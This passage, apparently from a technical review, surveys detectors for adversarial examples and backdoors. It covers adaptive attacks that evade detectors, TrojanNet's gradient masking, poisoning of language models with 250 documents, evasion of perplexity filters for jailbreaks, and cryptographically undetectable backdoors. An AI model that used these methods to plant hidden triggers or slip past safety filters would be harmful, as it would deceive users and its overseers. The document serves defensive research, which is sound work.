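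Instead of using a merged score, an attacker could add the detector's output to the loss as a penalty. But if that output varies by several orders of magnitude, no single weight will balance it against the other terms. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much more robust than it was. When developers report that an adaptive attack on their own detector failed, they may have chosen a poor loss.

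Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could evade a detector by Grosse and colleagues without access to the finished detector. They gave half the training data to the defender and half to the attacker, who trained a substitute and made images that evaded it. Those images also evaded the defender's detector.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defences had an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences, several of which flag suspicious inputs, and got past every one. Most of the original papers had included an adaptive test, but a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

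One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's logits change. Among standard attacks, Carlini-Wagner tends to produce images that are more sensitive to noise than ordinary images, as the developers expected, but PGD tends to produce images that are less sensitive.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore built images with an ordinary reaction to noise. They took an unaltered image x* from another class and changed x within the allowed limit to minimise

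‖Z(x′) − Z(x*)‖²,

which gives the altered image nearly the same logits as a real member of the wrong class. A 7 altered in this way would have the logits of an ordinary 3. With an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 17%. Averaging over the detector's random noise during the search reduced it to 0%.

The same method can work against many detectors that look for unusual activity, because the attacker copies activity that is normal for the wrong class. It also suggests a weakness in NIC's own adaptive test, which used an attack designed to keep hidden-layer activations close to those of the original image. Those activations normally lead to the right answer, so keeping them partly conflicted with the goal of causing a wrong one. Copying the later-layer activations of an ordinary image from the wrong class might succeed with smaller changes, although the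 attacker would still have to pass NIC's checks between layers.

### High-confidence attacks and trapdoors

An attacker can sometimes evade a detector without knowing how it works. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally stops once the wrong class has the highest logit, but a high-confidence version continues until that class leads by a set margin. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, cite the LID detector's vulnerability to images from this version as an example of how existing detectors had failed.

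Their own defence uses backdoors as bait. The defender chooses a secret pattern for each label that needs protection and trains the model to give that label to any image containing the pattern. An attacker who uses gradients to search for a way to reach the label should find this planted shortcut, or "trapdoor", before any natural weakness. The detector stores the neuron activity that each pattern causes and flags images that cause similar activity. In the main tests, it caught PGD, Carlini-Wagner and several other attacks with high accuracy.

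Those tests assumed the attacker could read the model but had no access to the detector or the training data. Before the final version of the paper appeared, Shan and colleagues worked with an outside collaborator to design attacks on the trapdoors. They acknowledge that these attacks weakened the defence, and they offer only preliminary results on repairing it.

Trapdoors also depend on how the attacker searches. An attacker who tries one brightness level after another isn't following a gradient towards the easiest shortcut, so there is little reason to expect the search to end in a trapdoor.

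### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors, each through its own score. Four used established scores: the classifier's highest probability, an "energy" calculated from all the logits, the distance from typical activations, and a logistic regression on activations. They then tested a new detector built around a second network, the verifier.

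The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. It then learns to assign the original labels to images that fool the classifier and are designed to mislead the verifier too. At run time, the detector's score is one minus the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer. If the classifier labels a scan as a 3 and the verifier assigns that label a probability of only 10%, the score is 0.9. The detector compares this score with a threshold set on ordinary images.

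The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The L∞ limit was 8/255 and the L2 limit was 3.

| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four older scores, L∞ | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Verifier, L∞ | 39% | 42% | 47% |
| Verifier, L2 | 3% | 2% | 62% |

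On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered images so that the older scores nearly always rated them as less suspicious than ordinary images. Each score had an AUROC (the chance of rating a random attack image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one) of about 3% or less, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training against aimed attacks accounts for most of the verifier's advantage. In one CIFAR-10 test, 99.8% of attack images got past the detector without this training, and 53.8% did with it. This training is close to adversarial training and has a similar limitation. The verifier trained only on L∞ changes, and on two of the three datasets it caught almost no L2 changes.

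Image size may explain why STL-10 was different. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 8/255, the L∞ limit, gives an L2 distance of at most about 1.7. The L2 attack was allowed a distance of 3, well beyond anything in the verifier's training. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96, where the same L∞ limit allows an L2 distance of up to 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept that size, the L2 attack on STL-10 was limited to a smaller distance than the attacks used in training could reach.

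Other recent evaluations also include the detector in the attack. Zhou and colleagues, whose detector tests images in batches, choose the changes δᵢ that maximise

Σ J(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) − S(D, D′),

where S is the detector's measure of how far the altered batch D′ differs from the ordinary images D. The first term rewards errors and the second penalises suspicion. The attack keeps to an L∞ limit, as do the detector-aware attacks in *GraphRectify*.

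*GeoDetect* (2026) tests a detector that compares each input with a batch of ordinary images. An attacker may know the method but not which images will be in the batch, so the researchers made the attack with one batch and ran the detector with another. This limit on the attacker's knowledge is realistic, but it makes the test easier for the detector than if the attacker knew the batch.

*SpaNN* also describes an adaptive content-based attack, which designs a patch to hide objects from an object detector while evading the SpaNN patch detector. A weight in the attack's objective sets how much evasion counts. As the patch became harder to detect, its ability to hide objects fell faster than SpaNN's ability to find it, so an attacker couldn't easily make a patch both stealthy and effective. The same patches also evaded earlier patch detectors, although the attack wasn't designed for them. For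 two of these, Jedi and Themis, detection fell well below what their own papers had reported for attackers who knew about the defence.

None of these tests used lighting changes chosen to evade a detector, though choosing them would take little skill. Suppose ten brightness levels make the classifier misread a scan, and the detector has a 90% chance of catching each one. If those chances were independent, at least one would get through 65% of the time. Neighbouring brightness levels look alike, so the real figure is probably lower. Still, a 90% detection rate on lighting changes chosen without the detector in mind is weak evidence that the detector would stop an attacker who can try them all.

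### Is detection easier than classification?

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose a system classifies an ordinary image correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either flags the altered image or still classifies it correctly. Anyone can turn it into a classifier that needs no alarm and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

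1. Run the system on the incoming image. If it doesn't flag the image, return its label.
2. If it does, search all the images within ε/2 of the incoming one for an image that the system doesn't flag, and return the label of that image.

For example, if ε = 0.2, an attacker might change a scanned 7 by 0.1. If the system flags the changed image, the classifier searches all images within 0.1 of it for one that the system doesn't flag. The original scan is unflagged and within that range, so the search always finds an image. That image is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 from the original. The system correctly labels every unflagged image within that distance of the original, so the label must be 7.

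Engineers use the same principle in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in the second step is far too slow for a real network, so the construction isn't a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr uses it to check published results. The construction needs no extra training data, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If a detector's results would imply a classifier far better than any known one, its evaluation probably didn't use a strong enough attack. Tramèr leaves open whether robust classification might need a slow search at run time, but notes that nobody has found a way to gain robustness like that.

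Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors. Few papers report the required figure directly, so he estimated it by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves at least 56% of images safe at an L2 distance of 4. With the best robust classifier, 10% were safe at a distance of 2.

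Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best available at the time. They include three of the detectors from the NIC comparison. (The entry for NIC reads "Ma & Liu (2019)", but its limits match the paper's settings.)

| Detector | Images and limit for the detector | Implied accuracy at half the limit | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
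| NIC | ImageNet, L∞ of 2/255 | At least 68% | 55% |
| LID | Digits, L2 of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |

This is slightly unfair to the detectors' developers, because most of them had tested fixed attacks and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of performance against the worst possible attack. But in practice a defence has to face the worst attack. Passing the check also doesn't show that a detector is robust. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors whose results implied nothing extraordinary, and the adaptive attack described above had already reduced it to 0%.

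Among defences with proven robustness, the results for detection and classification were close. A certified classifier withstood L∞ changes of 4/255 on 39% of CIFAR-10 images, and a certified detector handled changes of 8/255 on 37%.

The proof works for any measure of change in which two changes of 0.1 never add up to more than 0.2. L2 and L∞ have this property, but patch size doesn't. If an attacker puts a patch in the top left corner of an image, the search in the second step might add another in the bottom right, and a guarantee about single patches doesn't cover an image with two. Tramèr left open whether a similar result holds for patches, so detecting them could in principle be much easier than classifying patched images correctly.

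Uniform lighting changes fit the proof as long as no pixel reaches black or white, because two shifts of up to 0.1 add up to at most 0.2. The search is also fast, since only one number varies. A detector that handled every brightness shift up to 0.2 could therefore be turned into a practical classifier for shifts up to 0.1.

### Rotations and substitute models in the 2021 review

In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran eight detectors under the same conditions. Most of the attacks they used, including FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA, make small changes. The only content change was Engstrom and colleagues' search over rotations and shifts. They did not test lighting changes, patches or backdoors.

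The table compares five of the detectors. Each cell gives the average detection rate (%) on the gradient-based attacks, then, after the slash, the rate on rotated and shifted images. SFAD trains four extra classifiers, three of them on the network's activations, and flags an image when these classifiers have low confidence or their predictions differ from the network's.

| Detector | Digits | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
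|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 100 / 100 | 79 / 49 | 86 / 94 | 100 / 100 |
| SFAD | 90 / 98 | 52 / 93 | 50 / 97 | 35 / 73 |
| LID | 76 / 94 | 67 / 94 | 59 / 90 | 46 / 74 |
| Feature squeezing | 95 / 77 | 44 / 22 | 35 / 33 | 29 / 26 |
| MagNet | 79 / 2 | 10 / 2 | 40 / 15 | 1 / 0 |

Feature squeezing and MagNet did worse on rotations than on small changes, while SFAD and LID did better on rotations. MagNet's 2% detection rate on rotated digits is consistent with its design. A rotated 7 still consists of ordinary-looking pen strokes on a black background, so the autoencoder can rebuild it well. MagNet also had the strictest threshold, with a false positive rate below 1%, and would have caught more with a looser one.

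A separate version of LID was trained on each attack, including the rotations. NIC, SFAD, feature squeezing and MagNet were trained or had their thresholds set without attack images, so the rotations were new only for these four detectors.

On CIFAR-10, NIC caught 44% of the weakest FGSM images with a false positive rate of about 10%, whereas Ma and colleagues reported catching 100%. The untuned SVMs mentioned earlier could explain part of the difference, as could the compressed summary that the review used for the largest layers. On Tiny ImageNet, NIC caught 100% of the images from every attack, from the faintest to the strongest. Such a uniform result may reflect a quirk of the set-up.

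The review also reports an even sharper failure that involves no new kind of attack. It tested some images made on a substitute network, which for CIFAR-10 differed from the real one mainly by one extra layer that randomly switches off neurons during training. LID caught 94% of images from PGD with a limit of 8/255 when the attacker used the real network, but only 3% when the attacker used the substitute. Another detector, which combines density and uncertainty estimates, fell from 92% to 2%, while feature squeezing rose from 8% to 46%. A detector that learns from examples of an attack may therefore learn signs specific to one network, which disappear when the attacker uses a near-copy.

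High-confidence attacks also affected the detectors differently. When Aldahdooh and colleagues doubled this attack's strength setting on SVHN from 8 to 16, feature squeezing's detection rate fell from 32% to 16%, while NIC's rose from 82% to 94% and MagNet's from 35% to 69%. Squeezing is less likely to change a wrong answer when the network is more confident in it, but the attacker has to disturb the image and the network more to produce that answer.

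### Semantic cues in AEGIS

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, test a detector on a broader mix of attacks than most recent papers do. Besides FGSM and PGD, they use adversarial patches, geometric changes such as rotations, and "functional" attacks that alter texture, materials or context. AEGIS has three stages:

1. A network trained as part of a generative adversarial network sorts each image into one of six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, patch, functional or geometric.
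2. The system makes ten varied copies of the image, for example by flipping, blurring or brightening it, and measures how much the classifier's answers and inner features vary between them.
3. A final classifier uses five such measurements to choose one of the six categories and to estimate its own uncertainty.

The first stage's categories are types of attack, so it learns to recognise FGSM images and patched images. Although the paper calls this stage "semantic", it does not learn to check whether the objects in a scene belong together.

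The paper reports the AUROC for each attack:

| Attack on Tiny ImageNet | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.1% |
| PGD | 94.2% |
| Patch | 91.0% |
| Functional | 89.4% |
| Geometric | 88.3% |
| PGD combined with geometric changes, not used in training | 86.5% |

AEGIS was therefore somewhat weaker on content changes than on small ones, by five to six points on average, even though its first stage had trained on all five attacks. The combined attack is a fairly mild test of how AEGIS handles unfamiliar attacks, because the first stage had trained on both of its components separately. For AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which it had not trained on, Boughdiri and colleagues mention values of around 84% to 86%.

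Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The paper states that the final classifier was trained only on clean images, so it is unclear how it learned to identify five kinds of attack. In the published algorithm, no later stage uses the first stage's output, yet removing the first stage reportedly lowers the AUROC from 92.1% to 87.5%. A version labelled "no defense" still scores 80.2%.

The attacker in these tests had full access to the classifier, but the paper reports no attack aimed at AEGIS itself. Like *The Odds are Odd*, the second stage of AEGIS relies on the classifier giving unstable answers for altered images. An attacker could respond in the same way, by searching for an altered image whose classification stays as stable as an ordinary image's when it is flipped or brightened.

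### Colour changes and generated images

Attacks that recolour a photograph or rebuild it with a diffusion model are harder to test for, because no distance limit guarantees that the result still looks natural. Fazlija and colleagues asked both human participants and the language model GPT-4o to judge images from six attacks of this type. GPT-4o consistently flagged adversarial examples from four of them.

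The study used GPT-4o in place of human raters to judge whether an image looked modified. Photographs with a heavy colour filter also look modified, so a high suspicion score doesn't mean that a classifier will get the image wrong. Still, the result suggests that some unrestricted attacks leave traces that a general-purpose model can detect without training on the attack. Other researchers could use the study's public collection of 3,000 real and 7,000 adversarial images to measure the detection and false positive rates of ordinary detectors.

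### Perplexity filters for text

Language models have a similar problem. Some attacks on them use gradients to choose a string of words or word fragments that makes the model ignore its rules. The search picks each fragment for its effect, so the result often looks like gibberish. A perplexity filter takes advantage of this by using a language model to calculate how improbable a text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ ),

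where n is the number of fragments and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each one after reading those before it. If every fragment had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If each had a probability of 1 in 5,000, it is 5,000, and a threshold between the two separates them easily.

A harmful request in fluent English can have the same perplexity as a harmless one, so a perplexity filter can't tell them apart. Like a detector for faint noise, the filter detects a by-product of one way of searching for attacks. An attacker who knows about the filter can include fluency in the search, just as attackers on image classifiers include the detector's score. The filter can also flag unusual but harmless text, such as a list of serial numbers.

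## What do defences made for backdoors catch, and what do they miss?

The detectors described so far examine inputs as they reach the model. A defender who suspects a backdoor can also check the training data or the finished model before any altered input arrives.

### Looking for poisoned training data

In a BadNets attack, the training set contains stamped 7s with the label 3. After training, the network gives a stamped 7 and a genuine 3 the same answer, but for different reasons. It responds to the stamp in one image and to the pen strokes in the other. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use this difference to find the poisoned images:

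1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image with a given label through the network and record the activity of its last hidden layer.
3. Compress each record to a few numbers and split the images into two clusters.
4. Inspect or remove a cluster that is unusually small and clearly separate from the other.
5. Repeat for the remaining labels.

Suppose 6,000 training images have the label 3, and 600 of them are stamped 7s. The clusters should then contain about 5,400 and 600 images. The method always makes two clusters, so it also splits a clean class, but usually more evenly. A natural subgroup could still cause a false alarm, for example if one person in ten writes a 7 with a crossbar. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activity varies most and removes the images that lie farthest along it.

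Both methods need the poisoned data, and an attacker who sells or republishes a finished model has no reason to share it. They suit developers who collect their own data from untrusted sources. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020, concentrated on finished models instead. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can't see how they were trained.

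### Searching a model for its trigger

A backdoor gives an attacker a shortcut to one label. Turning an arbitrary scan into a convincing 3 normally means changing many pixels, but in a trojaned model a small stamp is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, look for such shortcuts by treating each label in turn as the attacker's possible target. For a label t, they use gradient descent to find a pattern δ and a mask m that minimise

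J((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ, t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is the loss for label t on the stamped images. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which for an opaque pattern is the number of pixels it covers. The search adjusts λ as it runs, so that the pattern stays as small as possible while still forcing label t on more than 99% of the images.

The result is one pattern per label, and an outlier test then checks whether any of them is suspiciously small. Suppose the patterns for the digits 0 to 9 have sizes of 51, 47, 59, 12, 54, 45, 62, 49, 55 and 43 pixels:

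1. The median size is 50.
2. The distances from the median are 1, 3, 9, 38, 4, 5, 12, 1, 5 and 7, and their own median is 5.
3. Multiplying 5 by 1.4826 gives 7.4. The constant makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve.
4. Dividing each distance by 7.4 gives the label's anomaly index, which is 5.1 for the digit 3 and at most 1.6 for any other digit.

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median, so here it flags only the 3. Medians make the test more sensitive because a single extreme value barely moves them. With the mean and standard deviation, the 3 would score only 2.7.

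Wang and colleagues tested four networks with BadNets backdoors and two face-recognition networks that Liu and colleagues had trojaned. All six had an index above 3, while the clean version of each network stayed below 2. But in a network that recognises 1,283 people, the test also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

The search finds the smallest pattern that works, which may not be the attacker's. For the digit network, it recovered 12 pixels of a 16-pixel square in the right place. For one of the trojaned face networks, the original stamp covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern of about 311 in a different position. The trojaning attack excites a chosen neuron, and other patterns can excite that neuron too.

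Even an inexact pattern can help repair the model. Wang and colleagues retrained the same face network on images that carried the recovered pattern and the correct labels. The original stamp's success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.7%.

### Blending each input with other images

A trigger has to work on many different pictures, so it usually keeps working when the picture around it changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to test incoming images. It blends each image with 100 random clean ones and runs the classifier on every blend. A blend of an 8 and a 5 should leave the classifier unsure, but if the 8 carries a trigger, the classifier will probably still give the attacker's answer with confidence.

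They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. If it is split evenly between two classes, the entropy is 1. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy is 0.08. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the image if the average is too low.

Setting the threshold requires only clean images. For one digit classifier, the clean images had a mean entropy of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. If the entropies follow a bell curve, 1% of them lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.196 − 2.33 × 0.074 = 0.024, compared with the 0.026 given in the paper.

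At that false positive rate, STRIP caught every stamped image in four of five tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In the fifth, with a small square on digits, it missed 1.85%, although the paper's text says the miss rate was always below 1%.

Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as checking whether the predicted class changes from blend to blend, but their formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend. If the blends of a clean 8 were classified as a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, each with 99% confidence, the average entropy would be 0.08, close to the range that STRIP flags. This may be why the digits were harder for STRIP. Clean CIFAR-10 images had a mean entropy of about 1, five times that of the digits, which left much more room for a threshold.

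STRIP flags an image when the classifier's answer stays the same despite changes to the image, whereas feature squeezing treats a stable answer as normal. STRIP should therefore be poor at detecting faint adversarial noise, because blending the image with others would disrupt the noise and leave the classifier unsure, as it would be with a blended clean image.

### Large triggers, partial triggers and styles

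Neural Cleanse and STRIP fail on different triggers, as their developers' own tests show:

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| One large trigger | Missed on traffic signs once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image | Caught every image with a faint cartoon over the whole picture |
| A separate trigger for each of many labels | Unreliable on traffic signs once more than 8 of the 43 labels had one | Caught at least 99.9% when all ten CIFAR-10 labels had one |
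| Several triggers for one label | Found one per run; three rounds of search and repair cut every trigger's success rate to below 5% | Caught all |
| A trigger that works only on some classes | Needs a separate search for each pair of classes | Probably missed |

The ten pattern sizes above show why Neural Cleanse misses large triggers. If the smallest working pattern for the 3 covered 40 pixels instead of 12, its index would fall from 5.1 to 1.3. The test also fails when a model has many backdoors, because small patterns are then no longer unusual. If five digits had patterns of 12 to 16 pixels and the other five kept sizes of 51 to 62, the smallest would score only 0.7. The search would still have found the small patterns, and a person looking at the list would notice two groups.

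For the partial backdoor, Gao and colleagues trained a trigger to work on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The stamped images had a different spread of entropies from clean ones, but a defender without stamped examples wouldn't know where to put the threshold.

Style triggers are a more basic problem for Neural Cleanse, which looks for one fixed pattern that works on every image. The sunset generator described earlier changes each picture differently, so there may be no such pattern. Reese and colleagues note that trigger searches generally rely on the trigger being consistent and small in some set of features. Some newer tools search among the network's internal features, or look for a transformation of the image along with a pattern. One of them, FeatureRE, identified trojaned models with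 93% accuracy in tests that included style changes and slight warping. STRIP could also miss style triggers, because blending a sunset picture with an ordinary one weakens the sunset effect.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can train against it. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a retraining method with extra terms that make the entropies of stamped images match those of clean ones. The trigger still worked on 95.16% of images, compared with 99.97% without the extra terms, and normal accuracy fell from 99.12% to 97.36%. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), the backdoor is part of the network's structure, and STRIP flagged none of the 20 images with triggers. The test was very small, but if STRIP had performed close to its original results, it would have caught nearly all of them.

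### How TrojanNet hides its gradient

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by following the gradient from clean images. TrojanNet, the attack introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020), removes most of the gradient that would lead to the trigger. It leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a second network with 32 neurons. This network reads a 4-by-4 area of the image and recognises 4,368 black-and-white patterns, each with five black pixels and eleven white ones. Tang and colleagues also trained it to output zero for other patterns and random pieces of photographs.

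They describe the combined model as

y = g(x) · h(x) + f(x) · (1 − h(x)),

where f is the original classifier, g gives the attacker's answer, and h is a switch that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. By the product rule, the gradient of the attacker's part is h · ∇g + g · ∇h. On a clean image h is practically zero, so the first term disappears. The second is small if the switch barely reacts to small changes in the image.

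Suppose the switch is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) of some score s. Its slope is 0.25 at s = 0 but only about 0.00005 at s = −10. If clean images score around −10, adjusting a pixel barely changes the switch, even though the right pattern would turn it fully on. This effect, called gradient masking, was used earlier as a defence against adversarial examples, but here it protects the attacker.

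TrojanNet put a backdoor in all 1,000 classes of an ImageNet classifier. Every trigger worked, and accuracy on normal images fell by 0.1 percentage points. In a traffic-sign test, Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored network an anomaly index close to that of a clean one.

The hidden gradient may not fully explain that result. Tang and colleagues gave TrojanNet a trigger for each of the 43 traffic signs but gave the two older attacks, which Neural Cleanse caught, only one target label each. A test that looks for a few unusual labels would work poorly on 43 backdoors even if the gradient weren't hidden. But the patterns Neural Cleanse recovered for TrojanNet were as large as those for clean labels, which suggests that the search did fail to find the triggers.

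Someone who inspected the model's structure might still notice an extra branch connected to one corner of the image. Tang and colleagues also suggest searching, for each neuron, for a small pattern that activates it. In a preliminary test, this search revealed the trigger's position.

### False alarms on clean models

A trigger search can succeed on a model that nobody has tampered with. A tool that checks only whether a small pattern forces a label couldn't distinguish planted backdoors from the natural ones that Tao and colleagues found in ordinary models. In object detection, success rates alone can't separate natural adversarial patches from trojan triggers. Reese and colleagues report that the natural patches can work more than 50% of the time, while triggers recovered from trojaned models often work only 50% to 70% of the time.

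T-Miner, a tool for text classifiers by Azizi and colleagues, adds a second condition. It trains a text generator to alter nonsense sentences until the classifier changes its answer, then collects the words the generator added. It keeps only the additions that change the answer for most texts. Some such additions can also be found for a clean model, so T-Miner flags a model only if at least one stands out from the rest in the classifier's internal activity. It correctly identified 98.75% of 1,100 models as clean or trojaned, without needing any real text.

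Ex-Ray, a tool from the TrojAI programme, compares a suspected trigger with the normal difference between two classes. Suppose a face network tells Alex from Brian only by the nose. A pattern that makes the network label Alex as Brian by imitating Brian's nose is a natural weakness, because it uses the feature that already separates the two men. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose values can be swapped to turn each class into the other. If the suspected trigger acts on mostly the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its overall accuracy by 25%.

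A false alarm of this kind can still be a useful warning. Wang and colleagues point out that the 23 labels their test wrongly flagged were easier to attack than the others.

### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI tested detectors blind. Research teams submitted their software, and the organisers ran it on clean and trojaned models that the teams had never seen. The main score was the AUC, another name for the AUROC, applied here to whole models instead of images. The final report lists these results, among others, for trigger searches and related methods:

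| Models | Date of the test | Best AUC listed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Network-security models | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The image results did not improve steadily, partly because the organisers changed the models and triggers between rounds. Scores also varied widely by method. In February 2021, one team's method scored 0.93 and another's 0.61 on the same task.

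Reese and colleagues consider trigger search arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it is slow. Wang and colleagues estimated that fully searching a face network with 2,622 labels would take up to 17 days. K-Arm, a TrojAI tool, cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the labels whose patterns were shrinking fastest. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model on any input. It is much faster, but it worked best on small models and when the developer had other clean and trojaned models to compare.

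Many detectors learned features specific to one test round. Changes in the learning rate, the length of training or the type of trigger could reduce their accuracy, and adapting them from images to text took substantial new work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

Removing a backdoor remains an open problem. Repairs such as the retraining described above can greatly reduce how often a trigger works, but Reese and colleagues warn that a defender can't be certain the model is clean afterwards.

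### Backdoors in language models

Planting a backdoor in a language model may take very little data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant, even though the largest model had trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest.

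Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images, because gradient descent can't change a word slightly. PICCOLO, another TrojAI tool, therefore replaces an unknown word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the words with the largest weights become candidate triggers. PICCOLO then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. On 3,839 text models, about half of them trojaned, its AUC was around 0.9.

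BAIT, which won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a hidden phrase makes a model write "Michael! He is the best!" Training on that sentence strengthens the links between its words, so if a tester adds "Michael" after ordinary prompts without the trigger, the trojaned model is unusually likely to continue with the rest of the sentence. BAIT tries each entry in the vocabulary as a possible first word and follows the most probable continuations. It flags the model if one continuation stays highly probable across many unrelated prompts. In a separate test on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods.

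These scores are hard to reconcile with the report's executive summary, which calls large language models a security crisis and traditional detection methods obsolete. Part of the explanation is that the backdoors in BAIT's tests produced a fixed sentence. If a trigger made a model write subtly insecure code, there might be no single sentence to recover. TrojAI also didn't test reasoning models, agents, or models with more than about seven billion parameters. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that backdoors with fixed outputs can be detected in fairly small models, but they provide little evidence about triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

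### The undetectability theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. This means that no efficient algorithm can do appreciably better than guessing at telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Their two main results differ in how much the defender may see.

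One type of backdoor can be added to any classifier, under the assumption that the defender can only query the classifier. It uses digital signatures, in which a private key produces a signature for a message and a public key lets anyone check it. The attacker adds a checker beside the classifier that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier answers as usual. The attacker can sign an input by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount in a loan application, and the checker then overrides the classifier's answer.

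This construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, even after seeing other signed inputs. But someone who reads the weights may notice the checker, because the basic construction doesn't hide it.

The other result holds even when the defender has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. One of them answers yes or no according to the sign of

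Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where training sets the weights wᵢ, while the vectors gᵢ and shifts bᵢ are random. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. They choose the vectors so that adding a secret key k to the input shifts every gᵢ · x by almost exactly a half, give or take a whole number. A shift of a half reverses the sign of a cosine: cos(2π · 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π · 0.6) is −0.81. All the cosines change sign together, so the answer flips. To distinguish these vectors from honest ones, a defender would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Spectral methods can't do it either.

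Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, but their second theorem proves a narrower claim. It doesn't cover networks that start from random weights and then change all of them during training, as most deep networks do. The researchers call the construction a proof of concept.

The theorems also leave some defences open:

- A client can demand a proof that the provider ran the agreed training method, with random numbers that the provider didn't choose. This doesn't help a client who relies on the provider to design the training.
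- A client can average the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise spoils normal answers.
- A defender may be able to recognise triggers as they arrive. In the cosine network, subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals the key. In the signature construction, anyone who has found the checker can run it on incoming inputs, because checking needs only the public key.

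A little extra training does not reliably remove a backdoor. The paper shows how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

### Why poisoned labels can't hide a cryptographic trigger

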